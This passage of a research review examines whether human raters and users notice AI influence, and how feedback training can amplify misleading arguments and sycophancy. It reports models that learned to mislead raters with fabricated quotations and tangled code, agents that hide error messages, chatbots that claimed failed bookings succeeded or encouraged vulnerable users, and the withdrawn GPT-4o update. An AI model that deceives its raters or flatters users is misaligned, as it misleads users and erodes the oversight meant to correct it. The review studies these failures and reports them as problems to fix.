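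People may also deny being influenced because they want to seem independent, which is harder to rule out. Potter and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports and the awareness of being observed may have biased their results. The best evidence against this explanation comes from Goethals and Reckman's 1973 study, in which high school students misremembered their earlier opinions even though the researchers had told them that they would check. That suggests a real mistake, at least about memory. Repeating the test with a chatbot would be useful.

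### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers already have most of the methods they need. Ikeda came closest to combining them, by asking for hypothetical answers and also collecting judgments from people who received no advice. But that comparison group was small, and its members answered earlier than the others and were not randomly assigned.

A better experiment would randomly assign people to read an argument for one side, an argument for the other, or a neutral text on the same subject. The neutral text matters because thinking about an issue can change people's answers even if nobody tries to persuade them. One of Potter and colleagues' participants said that writing down their thoughts had itself made them more confident. Everyone would give a judgment from 0 to 100 and say whether the text was slanted and in which direction. Those who had read an argument would then answer again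 as they thought they would have without it. For each side of the argument, the researchers would calculate:

Measured influence = readers' average judgment − control group's average judgment

Recognised influence = readers' average judgment − readers' average hypothetical judgment

Suppose readers average 60, the control group averages 50, and the readers think they would have averaged 56 without the argument. The argument moved them by ten points and they recognised four, or 40% of the influence. Researchers could give readers a reason to admit being influenced by paying everyone a bonus if the readers' average estimate came close to the control group's average. They should also keep everyone in the main analysis, including those who later misremember the text.

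This design is feasible. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, about 400 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting that readers had recognised only half of a ten-point shift. The trolley experiment recruited more people than this design would need, but divided them among many more conditions.

To measure the influence on individuals, researchers would need each person's judgment from before and after reading the text. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people who assessed legal cases before receiving incorrect AI support were more accurate than people who assessed them after receiving it. But giving a first judgment may commit people to it, as Jakesch and colleagues feared. Asking a randomly chosen half of participants for a first judgment would show whether asking for one changes the result.

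One pair of answers would still reveal little about any one person, because people's answers vary between occasions. Researchers could instead give each person 40 short questions, provide AI advice on a random half, and ask how far the advice had moved their answers on average. They could then compare each person's estimate with the measured shift. The dot experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* came close to this, with 30 trials for each algorithm, but it did not show how far people had underestimated any one algorithm's influence.

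## Are people who rate model outputs misled by the arguments they rate?

Most of the experiments so far asked people for their views on questions with no agreed answer, so researchers could only estimate influence by comparing groups. But raters often judge answers that are either right or wrong, and a researcher who knows the correct answers can count their mistakes. If raters approve the same wrong answer more often when it comes with a better argument, the argument has misled them, whatever they say about it afterwards.

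Wen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind. They compared small language models before and after RLHF to test whether training for approval made the answers more correct or only more convincing. Critics have since found serious flaws in the model training, but not in the part of the experiment that involved people.

### Two tasks and three measures

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a puzzle. For each task, Wen and colleagues needed a way to determine true correctness, the rater's verdict and the score used in training.

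An answer to a reading question counted as truly correct if it matched the one chosen earlier by a panel of three to five people with no time limit. A program counted as correct if it passed every test that came with the puzzle, an average of 34 tests per puzzle.

*Human approval* came from the 35 readers, who had a three-minute limit, and from ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own inputs. Raters chose one of five levels of confidence that the output was correct, from 0% to 100%. Only levels above 50% counted as approval, so "unsure" did not.

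Wen and colleagues tried two reward models as the *training reward* in the reading task. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments in an earlier experiment, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule instead. In a pilot study, people had tried each program on an average of only 2.4 simple inputs, so the rule rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. Its results correlated with the raters' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as the raters' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

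The raters were probably better than average. Wen and colleagues began with 45 readers and 20 programmers and dropped the careless ones, including readers who blindly agreed with the model. Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

### More approval without more correct answers

The table shows how the raters' verdicts changed after RLHF. The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted as correct.

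| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, in points | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups. Readers were not very accurate to begin with, given that random guessing would be wrong half the time, and they did worse than guessing after the model was trained on the earlier verdicts. They may also have become less willing to accept right answers. If about half of the model's answers were right both before and after training, the first row implies that approval of right answers fell by about ten points.

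The false positive rates are the best evidence that the arguments misled people. Wen and colleagues calculated them only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Each reading question had two possible answers, so the model must have picked the same wrong answer both times, and only its argument had changed. Raters did not know which version of the model they were judging, and none saw the same question twice.

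Lower effort doesn't explain the result. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds compared with 540) and tested them a little more. The problem was also widespread, as more than 70% of readers and nine of the ten programmers made more mistakes when judging the trained model's outputs.

The raters' comments suggest that RLHF made the model's mistakes harder to spot. Before RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws, such as drifting from defending one answer to defending the other. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent, and their invented or selectively chosen quotations were more relevant. The model's programs also became harder to read. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.1% of the official tests, and its structure was clear enough for the rater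 to see that it had missed a condition. The trained model's program passed only 32.6%, but its logic was so tangled that the rater had to rely on testing. The rater accepted it after it passed all three of the tests they tried.

Raters also became more confident in some of their mistakes. Readers marked more wrong answers as correct with 100% confidence, while programmers mostly did so with 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues advise caution about these figures because they designed the payments to discourage people from answering "unsure". Confidence is also only indirect evidence of whether raters noticed the arguments' influence. A rater who is certain that a wrong answer is correct evidently doesn't think the argument has misled her, but the researchers did not ask raters how much the arguments had affected their verdicts.

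For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on true correctness and had people judge answers to 160 of the same questions. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. Training did not reward the reading model for explaining its answers well, and its unconvincing arguments led many raters to answer "unsure". Programmers' confidence rose and became more accurate. The contrast suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem and that reinforcement learning does not inevitably make models misleading.

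### A model that had not read the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that the reward was imperfect in a way that few developers would accept. They had planned to build on the experiment and began by rerunning the reading task with the original code and the Chatbot Arena reward. As before, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even before RLHF, the original model had answered B to 88.5% of the questions.

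The likely cause was that the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Llama 2, the model that Wen and colleagues trained, could have processed more than eight times as much. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and it classified 86% to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to settle the question. This estimate depends on GPT-4o's accuracy, but it answered more than 90% of the questions correctly from the full stories.

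We can work out roughly how well a model could do in these conditions. Suppose it correctly answers the 13% of questions that it has enough information for and guesses the rest:

0.13 × 100% + 0.87 × 50% ≈ 57%

Its accuracy was about 52% before RLHF, so it had very little room to improve.

The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story, so it could not tell a real quotation from an invented one. Training could therefore do little to improve correctness, but it could still make the arguments sound better. The missing text may also explain why the model writing the arguments invented evidence even before RLHF.

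Readers of the original paper could easily have missed this. The table of training inputs in its appendix doesn't list the story for the reward model, but it doesn't list it for the model writing the answers either, and that model did receive the shortened version.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the problem by giving the full story to both the answering model and the reward model, switching to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and having the model give its reasoning before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, and the reward rose with it. In the original setup, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

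Because they had changed several things at once, they also ran a version with the new model and the reasoning step but with the original restrictions on the story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows that access to the story accounted for most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so cutting the stories can't fully explain the original pattern. Even when accuracy stays flat, a rising reward may mean the model is learning to sound right without being right, which was Wen and colleagues' original concern.

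The programming task had a milder version of the same flaw. The code cut off roughly a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have encouraged dense code, which is harder for people to check. Wen and colleagues also rewarded programs for passing two easy tests because raters tended to use easy tests, so it isn't surprising that the trained programs passed those raters' checks. The result shows what can happen when a reward is based on a hasty rater's habits, but a developer with all 34 tests would presumably use them.

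Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three setups, the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. They did not repeat the human study, so we don't know how often people would accept the corrected model's wrong answers. That model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and its arguments for those answers may have been very persuasive. The critics accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they dispute whether this experiment shows how often ordinary training leads models to do so.

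Wen and his co-authors replied that the information was missing by design. They argue that real raters can't check a long article for every answer, so a reward model without the article simulates realistic supervision. They also note that common training software cuts off long texts and that companies with less computing power than the leading labs may have to accept this.

The point about raters is partly fair, but it doesn't justify the setup. The raters in the study could look up a quotation in the passage, even if they rarely had time to check everything, whereas the reward model couldn't look up anything. The raters' lack of time also doesn't explain why the model answering the question should see only a tenth of the story. The experiment may be more relevant to work where the judge can't see the evidence, such as rating an AI agent's summary of a long task without seeing the work itself.

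The critique leaves the findings about people largely intact, because the raters had the full passage and the flaws in training affected how the arguments were produced, not how people responded to them. Raters with three minutes and a financial incentive to be right accepted many more wrong answers when the arguments were better. But the claim that standard RLHF produces such arguments by accident is much weaker than it seemed in 2024. For the reading task, the best current evidence is that a model with access to the full story learned to answer correctly more often.

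### Confident and flattering answers

Other research supports the finding about raters. Wen and colleagues cite *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, as evidence that people approve flawed answers that sound assertive. They cite *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, as evidence that people also approve flawed answers that agree with the user. Sharma and colleagues used natural prompts in their main experiments, but in their human studies they instructed the model to deceive people. The human studies therefore show that raters can be fooled, but not how often a model would fool them without such instructions.

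More recent experiments measure how agreement affects people's ratings of advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested 11 models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

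They then asked 800 Americans to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. They randomly assigned each participant to a version told to treat the user's actions as justified or one told to treat them as unjustified. After eight exchanges, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than people who had talked to the other version. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated the quality of its responses 9% higher and trusted it more. In two further experiments, people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read a single reply. They rated flattering replies 9% higher in one experiment and 15% higher in the other.

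In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, participants frequently described the flattering model as objective, fair or honest. People mentioned objectivity about equally often whichever version they had used, so flattery doesn't seem to have made the model look more objective. Since the instructions had fixed both models' verdicts in advance, these descriptions suggest that many people missed the slant in either direction.

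This differs from the experiments on sycophantic political chatbots, where participants saw the agreeable chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased. The measure may explain the difference, because Cheng and colleagues counted what people happened to write in their comments, which is less sensitive than asking everyone for a rating. People may also be quicker to suspect bias in an argument about gun control than in advice about a quarrel with a friend.

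As in the experiments on moral advice, participants' ratings of a reply were a poor guide to how much it influenced them. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written an AI-written reply. These participants rated its quality 0.64 points higher than did those who believed it came from an AI system, but the flattery affected both groups' judgments of the dispute about equally.

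The experiments compared replies that took participants' side with replies that condemned them, and it is hardly surprising that people preferred the former. There was no balanced version, so the experiments do not show that people prefer flattery to balanced advice. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral comparison is hard to design because people often read supposedly neutral replies as approval. Paid raters may also care less than these participants did, at least when scoring advice about a stranger's dispute. But many raters now hold their own conversations with the model, and some of those conversations may well concern their own lives.

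*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence that people like flattery only up to a point. Its 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Each person first said which way they were leaning, and was then randomly assigned to decide alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot already gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

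This is compatible with the results of Cheng and colleagues, who compared approval with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a moderate amount of agreement with a larger amount. Raters may reward a model for becoming fairly agreeable but penalise it for going much further. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their participants' standard opening messages to 102 other models and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time.

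Conlon and Schwardmann's main result was that the ordinary chatbot, despite its bias, brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had expected it to drive people apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think that users are accustomed to agreeable chatbots and discount their support, but still learn from the information they provide. The more sycophantic version brought people together less, and they also liked it less. This suggests that they sensed something was wrong but did not fully correct for it.

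### How firmly raters hold their preferences

Arguments can more easily influence raters who have no firm preference to begin with. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firm raters' preferences are by adapting choice blindness research to RLHF. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers, picked the better one in each pair and then explained their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected instead of the one they had chosen. They did not detect 91% of these swaps.

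One pair of answers explained why people call Lucifer the "morning star". A participant chose the answer that mentioned the planet Venus. The page then replaced it with the other answer, which wrongly stated that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". In other cases, people didn't notice the swap but their explanations still matched the answer they had originally chosen, so some of them had kept a trace of their real preference.

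The 91% figure does not mean that most ratings are wrong. In ordinary rating work, nobody swaps the answers, and the system records the choice before the rater explains it. The participants also saw only one answer on the explanation page, without its A or B label, and had little reason to memorise two unfamiliar texts. But the experiment extends the earlier doubts about written explanations to people who compare AI answers. In the open-access example, the statistics may have persuaded the rater or may just have been the most convenient reason to give.

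Raters can also be inconsistent in ways that don't cancel out. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two sets of ratings that developers could use for RLHF. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The average ratings shifted by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing raters at random would also flip some close votes, but the errors they found leaned in a particular direction. They argue that people often invent a preference when asked for one. Their analysis doesn't show that AI-written arguments caused the inconsistency, but a newly invented preference is probably easier to sway.

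### Seeing the model's answer first

Some raters see a model's label before they give their own. Organisations increasingly have a model label texts and then ask people to check the labels. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how independent people's judgments are of the labels they check.

Researchers recruited 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations. The main set was 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about health and vaccination during the Covid pandemic. Annotators chose from 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some annotators worked alone, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4, either as a list or as highlighted options.

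The majority of annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions and between 81% and 87% when they saw its suggestions, depending on how the labels appeared. All five annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 8% of its labels without suggestions and on 38% when its choices were already highlighted. Much of the annotators' agreement with one another therefore came from seeing the same suggestions.

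The suggestions also made GPT-4 look much more accurate. Schroeder and colleagues measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines two proportions. If P is the share of the model's labels that the annotators also chose, and R is the share of the annotators' labels that the model found, then:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-4's labels averaged 0.47 against those of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The models' labels were the same in both comparisons, so the scores rose only because the people meant to check those labels answered differently from the people who had worked alone.

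The effect on a single theme could be large. Annotators working alone found only four excerpts in which someone described basing decisions on data, making this the rarest personal motivation for vaccination in the study. Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions as a list found 19, which tied it with the second most common motivation. A health department could draw quite different conclusions about the community from those two counts.

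The annotators with help weren't necessarily wrong, because the themes are subjective and GPT-4 may have pointed out some that people working alone had overlooked. Schroeder and colleagues did not have experts judge which labels were better. Either way, we can't use the second set of labels to measure how good GPT-4 is, because we don't know which of them the annotators would have chosen without it.

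It is also unclear how much the annotators noticed GPT-4's influence. They could see its suggestions and generally rated them as helpful, but nobody asked how many labels they would have chosen differently on their own. Those who were told that the suggestions came from AI found them about as helpful as those who weren't told. Annotators who saw suggestions were no faster than those who worked alone and did about as well on questions that tested their basic understanding of the task, but they were more confident in their answers.

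## What happens when a model is trained on judgments it has influenced?

An argument that misleads a rater causes only one wrong score at first. But if a developer trains a model on that score, the model becomes more likely to write similar arguments. Those arguments mislead more raters, whose scores go into the next round of training. This can happen without the model intending it. Some of its answers happen to be more persuasive than others, raters approve those more often, and training makes whatever they approved more common.

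### An invented example

Suppose training could lead a model to either of two policies, or ways of choosing what to write. Policy A gives plain answers, while policy B gives slightly less accurate answers with much better arguments. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 60% | 55% |
| Right answers that raters approve | 90% | 90% |
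| Wrong answers that raters approve | 40% | 65% |
| Overall approval | 70% | about 79% |

The last row follows from the others:

Approval of A = 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.70

Approval of B = 0.55 × 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.65 ≈ 0.79

A developer who trains for approval gets policy B, which is wrong more often and makes mistakes that are harder to catch. Even with a smaller advantage, B would win more approval than A once raters accepted about 46% of its wrong answers, compared with 40% of A's. Wen and colleagues measured rises of 18 to 24 percentage points in this rate, though ordinary training might produce smaller ones because of the flaws in their training setup.

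Persuasive arguments also weaken the incentive to be right. Under policy A, replacing a wrong answer with a right one raises its chance of approval by 50 points, from 40% to 90%. Under policy B, the same change raises it by only 25 points. That is still an incentive, so a model that can easily find more right answers will learn to give them, as happened when Chandna and colleagues corrected the reading task. The danger is greatest when a model has difficulty finding right answers but can easily make wrong ones sound right.

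### Why more raters don't help

If a developer estimates a policy's accuracy by averaging the verdicts of n independent raters, the expected squared error of that estimate is:

bias² + variance / n

The bias is the gap between the raters' average verdict and the truth, and the variance measures how widely individual verdicts scatter. Hiring more raters reduces the error from variance but not the bias. Raters overstate policy B's accuracy by about 24 percentage points, so the typical error is about 27 points with 10 verdicts and still about 24 with 10,000.

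Adding raters can even make the developer more likely to choose the worse policy, B. With 20 verdicts on each policy, A would come out ahead by luck about one time in five. With 1,000 verdicts on each, B would win almost every time.

A developer who knew the size of the bias could subtract it, and the obvious way to measure it is to ask the raters. Suppose they would have accepted only 40% of B's wrong answers if B had argued as plainly as A, so that rhetoric added 25 percentage points to the acceptance rate for those answers. If raters reported this accurately, the developer could lower B's overall approval to 67.5%, and A would win. If they recognised only 10 of the 25 points, B's corrected approval would be about 74% and it would still win. They would need to recognise almost four-fifths of the influence for A to win. In the trolley experiment, the researchers found no detectable sign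 that people advised by ChatGPT had recognised any of its influence on them.

Ratings from real users suggest that it matters whether people notice a model's influence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated classifier to examine more than 500,000 interactions with Claude that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs because of the model gave positive ratings at a higher rate than average. The rate was much lower among users who appeared to have acted against their own values on its advice, often because they regretted what they had done. Training on these ratings would therefore discourage the harm that users had recognised, but it would also reinforce the harm they had missed.

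This comparison is partly circular, because expressions of regret were among the signs the classifier used to identify people who had acted against their values. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more accurate reply. Still, the comparison is some of the only evidence from ordinary use that ratings depend on whether people notice the influence.

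### How training amplifies a preference

A mild bias among raters can produce a large change in a model. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse an idealised version of RLHF. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

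For example, suppose a model initially agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time and corrects it otherwise. Suppose also that raters prefer agreement in 73% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to give agreement one more point than correction. With this same rater preference, the trained model agrees about 40% of the time when β = 1, 65% when β = 2, and 83% when β = 3.

Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement with a mistake becomes more common exactly when training multiplies the probability of agreeing answers by more, on average, than that of corrections. When training changes the model only slightly, this depends on which kind of answer has the higher average reward. They trace that difference to comparisons in which raters choose between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Their proofs assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, so they describe the direction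 of the effect better than its size. Shapira and colleagues also show that training can amplify agreement only a little if the model almost never agreed with the mistake beforehand.

Shapira and colleagues tested how common the problem is, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, so the same reward model can make a chatbot more flattering on one subject and more honest on another.

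Raters can't be the only source of sycophancy, however. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of fairly small open models, from before any training as assistants to the finished product. The earliest versions already deferred to claims in a prompt, and more to a professor's than to an unreliable person's, presumably because they had learned to from human writing. They largely kept their answers when a user simply objected, but every later version changed its answers more often. Some of those later versions had learned only from example answers and not yet from preferences, so preference training can't fully explain even this kind of sycophancy.

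### Raters who see only part of what happened

The raters in the invented example could be fooled by good arguments, but raters can also go wrong because they never see the evidence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI agent that installs software while a person reads the log. If an installation fails, the agent can add a short command that suppresses the error message. The log then looks clean, and a person who isn't suspicious enough will prefer it to a log that shows the error. Training on that preference teaches the agent to suppress error messages.

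Lang and colleagues prove that failures of this kind must take at least one of two forms. The main idea needs only one equation, which compares how good a policy looks to the rater with how good it is:

apparent quality = true quality + overestimation − underestimation

In the invented example, policy A is 60% accurate but looks 70% accurate, because raters add 16 points by accepting wrong answers and subtract 6 by rejecting right ones. Policy B is 55% accurate but looks 78.75% accurate, because the same errors add 29.25 points and subtract 5.5. Nearly all of policy B's apparent advantage over policy A comes from raters accepting more wrong answers.

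Suppose the policy that looks best is not the one that is best. Compared with the best policy, it has higher apparent quality but lower true quality. By the equation, it must have either more overestimation or less underestimation. Lang and colleagues call the first *deceptive inflation*, and the suppressed error is an example. They call the second *overjustification*, in which the model does worse work to make a better impression. For instance, an agent might print a long log to prove that an installation succeeded, although the user would rather not read it.

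The theorem assumes that a fixed rule determines what the rater sees from what happened, and that raters choose based on what they believe happened. It also assumes an unlimited number of comparisons, so it is another reason to doubt that hiring more raters will help. It doesn't establish how often the best-looking policy differs from the best one.

Developers may sometimes be able to correct for what raters can't see. In simple simulations, training that accounted for the raters' limited view found the best policy in three of four cases where standard training had failed, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck. In other cases, the raters' comparisons don't contain the necessary information. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so developers can't learn from any number of comparisons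 how much the rater objects to the hiding.

Lang and colleagues assume that the model can't directly tell the rater how its work went, and they leave models that do so for future research. That case is important because an agent that writes a persuasive report on its own work could mislead a rater both by what it leaves out and by how it argues.

### People whose standards change

Lang and colleagues treat the rater's standards as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead makes the score for an action depend on the person's current state of mind, including beliefs and preferences, which the system's actions can change.

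In their main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so showing him one earns −100 points. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he gives +100 points for each one after that. If he sees one at each of three steps, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him, even though he would have objected at the start.

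Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple settings in which a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after leaving it. Suppose the system can earn a higher long-run average score by changing the person than by leaving them unchanged. Then, if it plans far enough ahead, every best policy involves changing them.

Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably solve the problem, because some influence raises the system's score immediately. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to a system that is scored only by the person's final state of mind. Converting Bob raises that score after a single step, because the score ignores what Bob thought before. A rater who scores an argument is in a similar position, because they have already read it and may have been influenced by it.

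The researchers compared eight rules for deciding whose standards should count, including the person's initial standards, their final ones, and those they would have had without the system. Each rule either allowed undesirable influence in some settings or was so cautious that it could rule out everything except doing nothing. Their mathematics can't separate good influence from bad, because the numbers in Bob's example could also describe someone who learns to enjoy exercise.

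These results assume that the designer knows exactly how people's standards change and can define "doing nothing". They show what a perfect optimiser would have an incentive to do in deliberately simple examples. The problem is also easier for factual ratings than for moral or political ones. A developer who asks whether an answer is correct knows that the standard she wants is the verdict of a well-informed person with plenty of time, but she can't practically measure it for every answer.

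### Evidence from training

The proofs don't show whether real training methods produce these strategies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from language models that simulated users. In one task, the chatbot tried to make bookings with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. After training, it told users that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip by asking, for example, whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

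In another task, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement to give in, the chatbot learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A developer looking at average behaviour could easily miss this. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change, and in the 2% case the trained model scored the same as the original.

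The obvious remedies had mixed results. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped claiming false successes but became more likely to steer users away from booking. Adding safety examples to the training data, up to 75% of the total, barely changed how the therapy chatbot behaved. The examples improved its test scores, though, which could give a developer false confidence.

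No real people took part, and the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. They acknowledge that one of their four tasks was unrealistic. The experiments therefore show that training can teach a model to find and exploit such feedback even when it is rare, but not how many real users would give it.

Meta has tested training on feedback from real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a message with a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with rewards for helpfulness and safety, giving the heart prediction no weight in the first, a little in the second and more in the third. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the third version received 28% more hearts than the first.

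It also scored 16% lower on helpfulness, according to a reward model trained on expert ratings. Users often gave hearts at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, even though saying goodbye did not cause the approval. The chatbot learned to say "bye" more often, from 0.72% of replies in the first version to 2.8% in the third, which sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing.

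This is good evidence for the second half of the loop, in which ratings change what a model writes. It is weaker evidence for the first half, since someone who sends a heart to a cheerful message may not have misjudged anything. Also, only about 0.1% of messages received hearts, so the extra 28% came from a small number of reactions.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in late April 2025 and began to withdraw within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

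Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't specifically report sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it in its release process. The company chose to follow the users' ratings over the testers' impressions, which it later called "the wrong call."

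So the same kind of feedback helped train the model and then made the result look like an improvement. A developer can't use a measure to check for a bias that the measure contains. OpenAI also said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it is an early assessment without published figures. The update combined several changes, including some to the model's memory of past conversations, and OpenAI did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company caught the problem quickly because the flattery was noticeable, and a subtler slant could have lasted much longer.

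### Users and paid raters

Nearly all of this evidence from training concerns users, and it doesn't apply directly to paid raters. Users choose when to give feedback, often on answers about their own lives, while paid raters follow guidelines and usually judge answers to someone else's question. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that training on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts produces more sycophancy than training on independent ratings, because people tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs.

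Williams and colleagues point out another advantage of paid raters over users. A model usually has no information about the particular rater who will judge its answer, so training can only favour arguments that work on raters in general. But a user's messages may reveal that she is lonely or easily persuaded, and a model can respond differently to her than to everyone else.

A test at Anthropic also suggests that a developer's reward model doesn't necessarily share users' preferences. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. But when Sharma and colleagues used a standard Anthropic reward model to choose the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts, replies that carried this risk did not become much more or less common.

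Users' tastes may also limit the loop. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment liked the more sycophantic chatbot less, and there is weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again. This should discourage developers from making flattery too obvious, but it offers less protection against arguments that people don't recognise as slanted.

Paid raters who hold their own conversations with a model are in much the same position as users. As Williams and colleagues note, those conversations reveal something about the raters, just as users' messages do. The raters may also be judging answers to their own questions, and Shapira and colleagues expect that arrangement to produce more sycophancy.

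## Are expert overseers and red-teamers better protected?

Most participants in the experiments so far were not experts in what they were judging. A developer could instead give the important judgments to people who know the subject, have more time and bear responsibility for mistakes. The table compares typical versions of these roles, although individual jobs vary a lot.

| | Rater | Red-teamer | Overseer |
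|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Often general | In making models fail, sometimes also in a subject such as biology | Usually in the work under review |
| Time for a judgment | Minutes | Hours or days | Anything from seconds to weeks |
| Exposure to the model | A single answer or a conversation | Long conversations | Often daily |
| Independent checks | Limited by time and by what is on the screen | Good for harmful outputs, poor for the model's motives | Good for code with tests, poor for a decision to release a model |
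| Result of a wrong approval | One bad score among many | A danger that nobody fixes | Immediate harm |

Researchers have tested each of these factors to some degree, but mostly on doctors, programmers and students, not on people who oversee AI development.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

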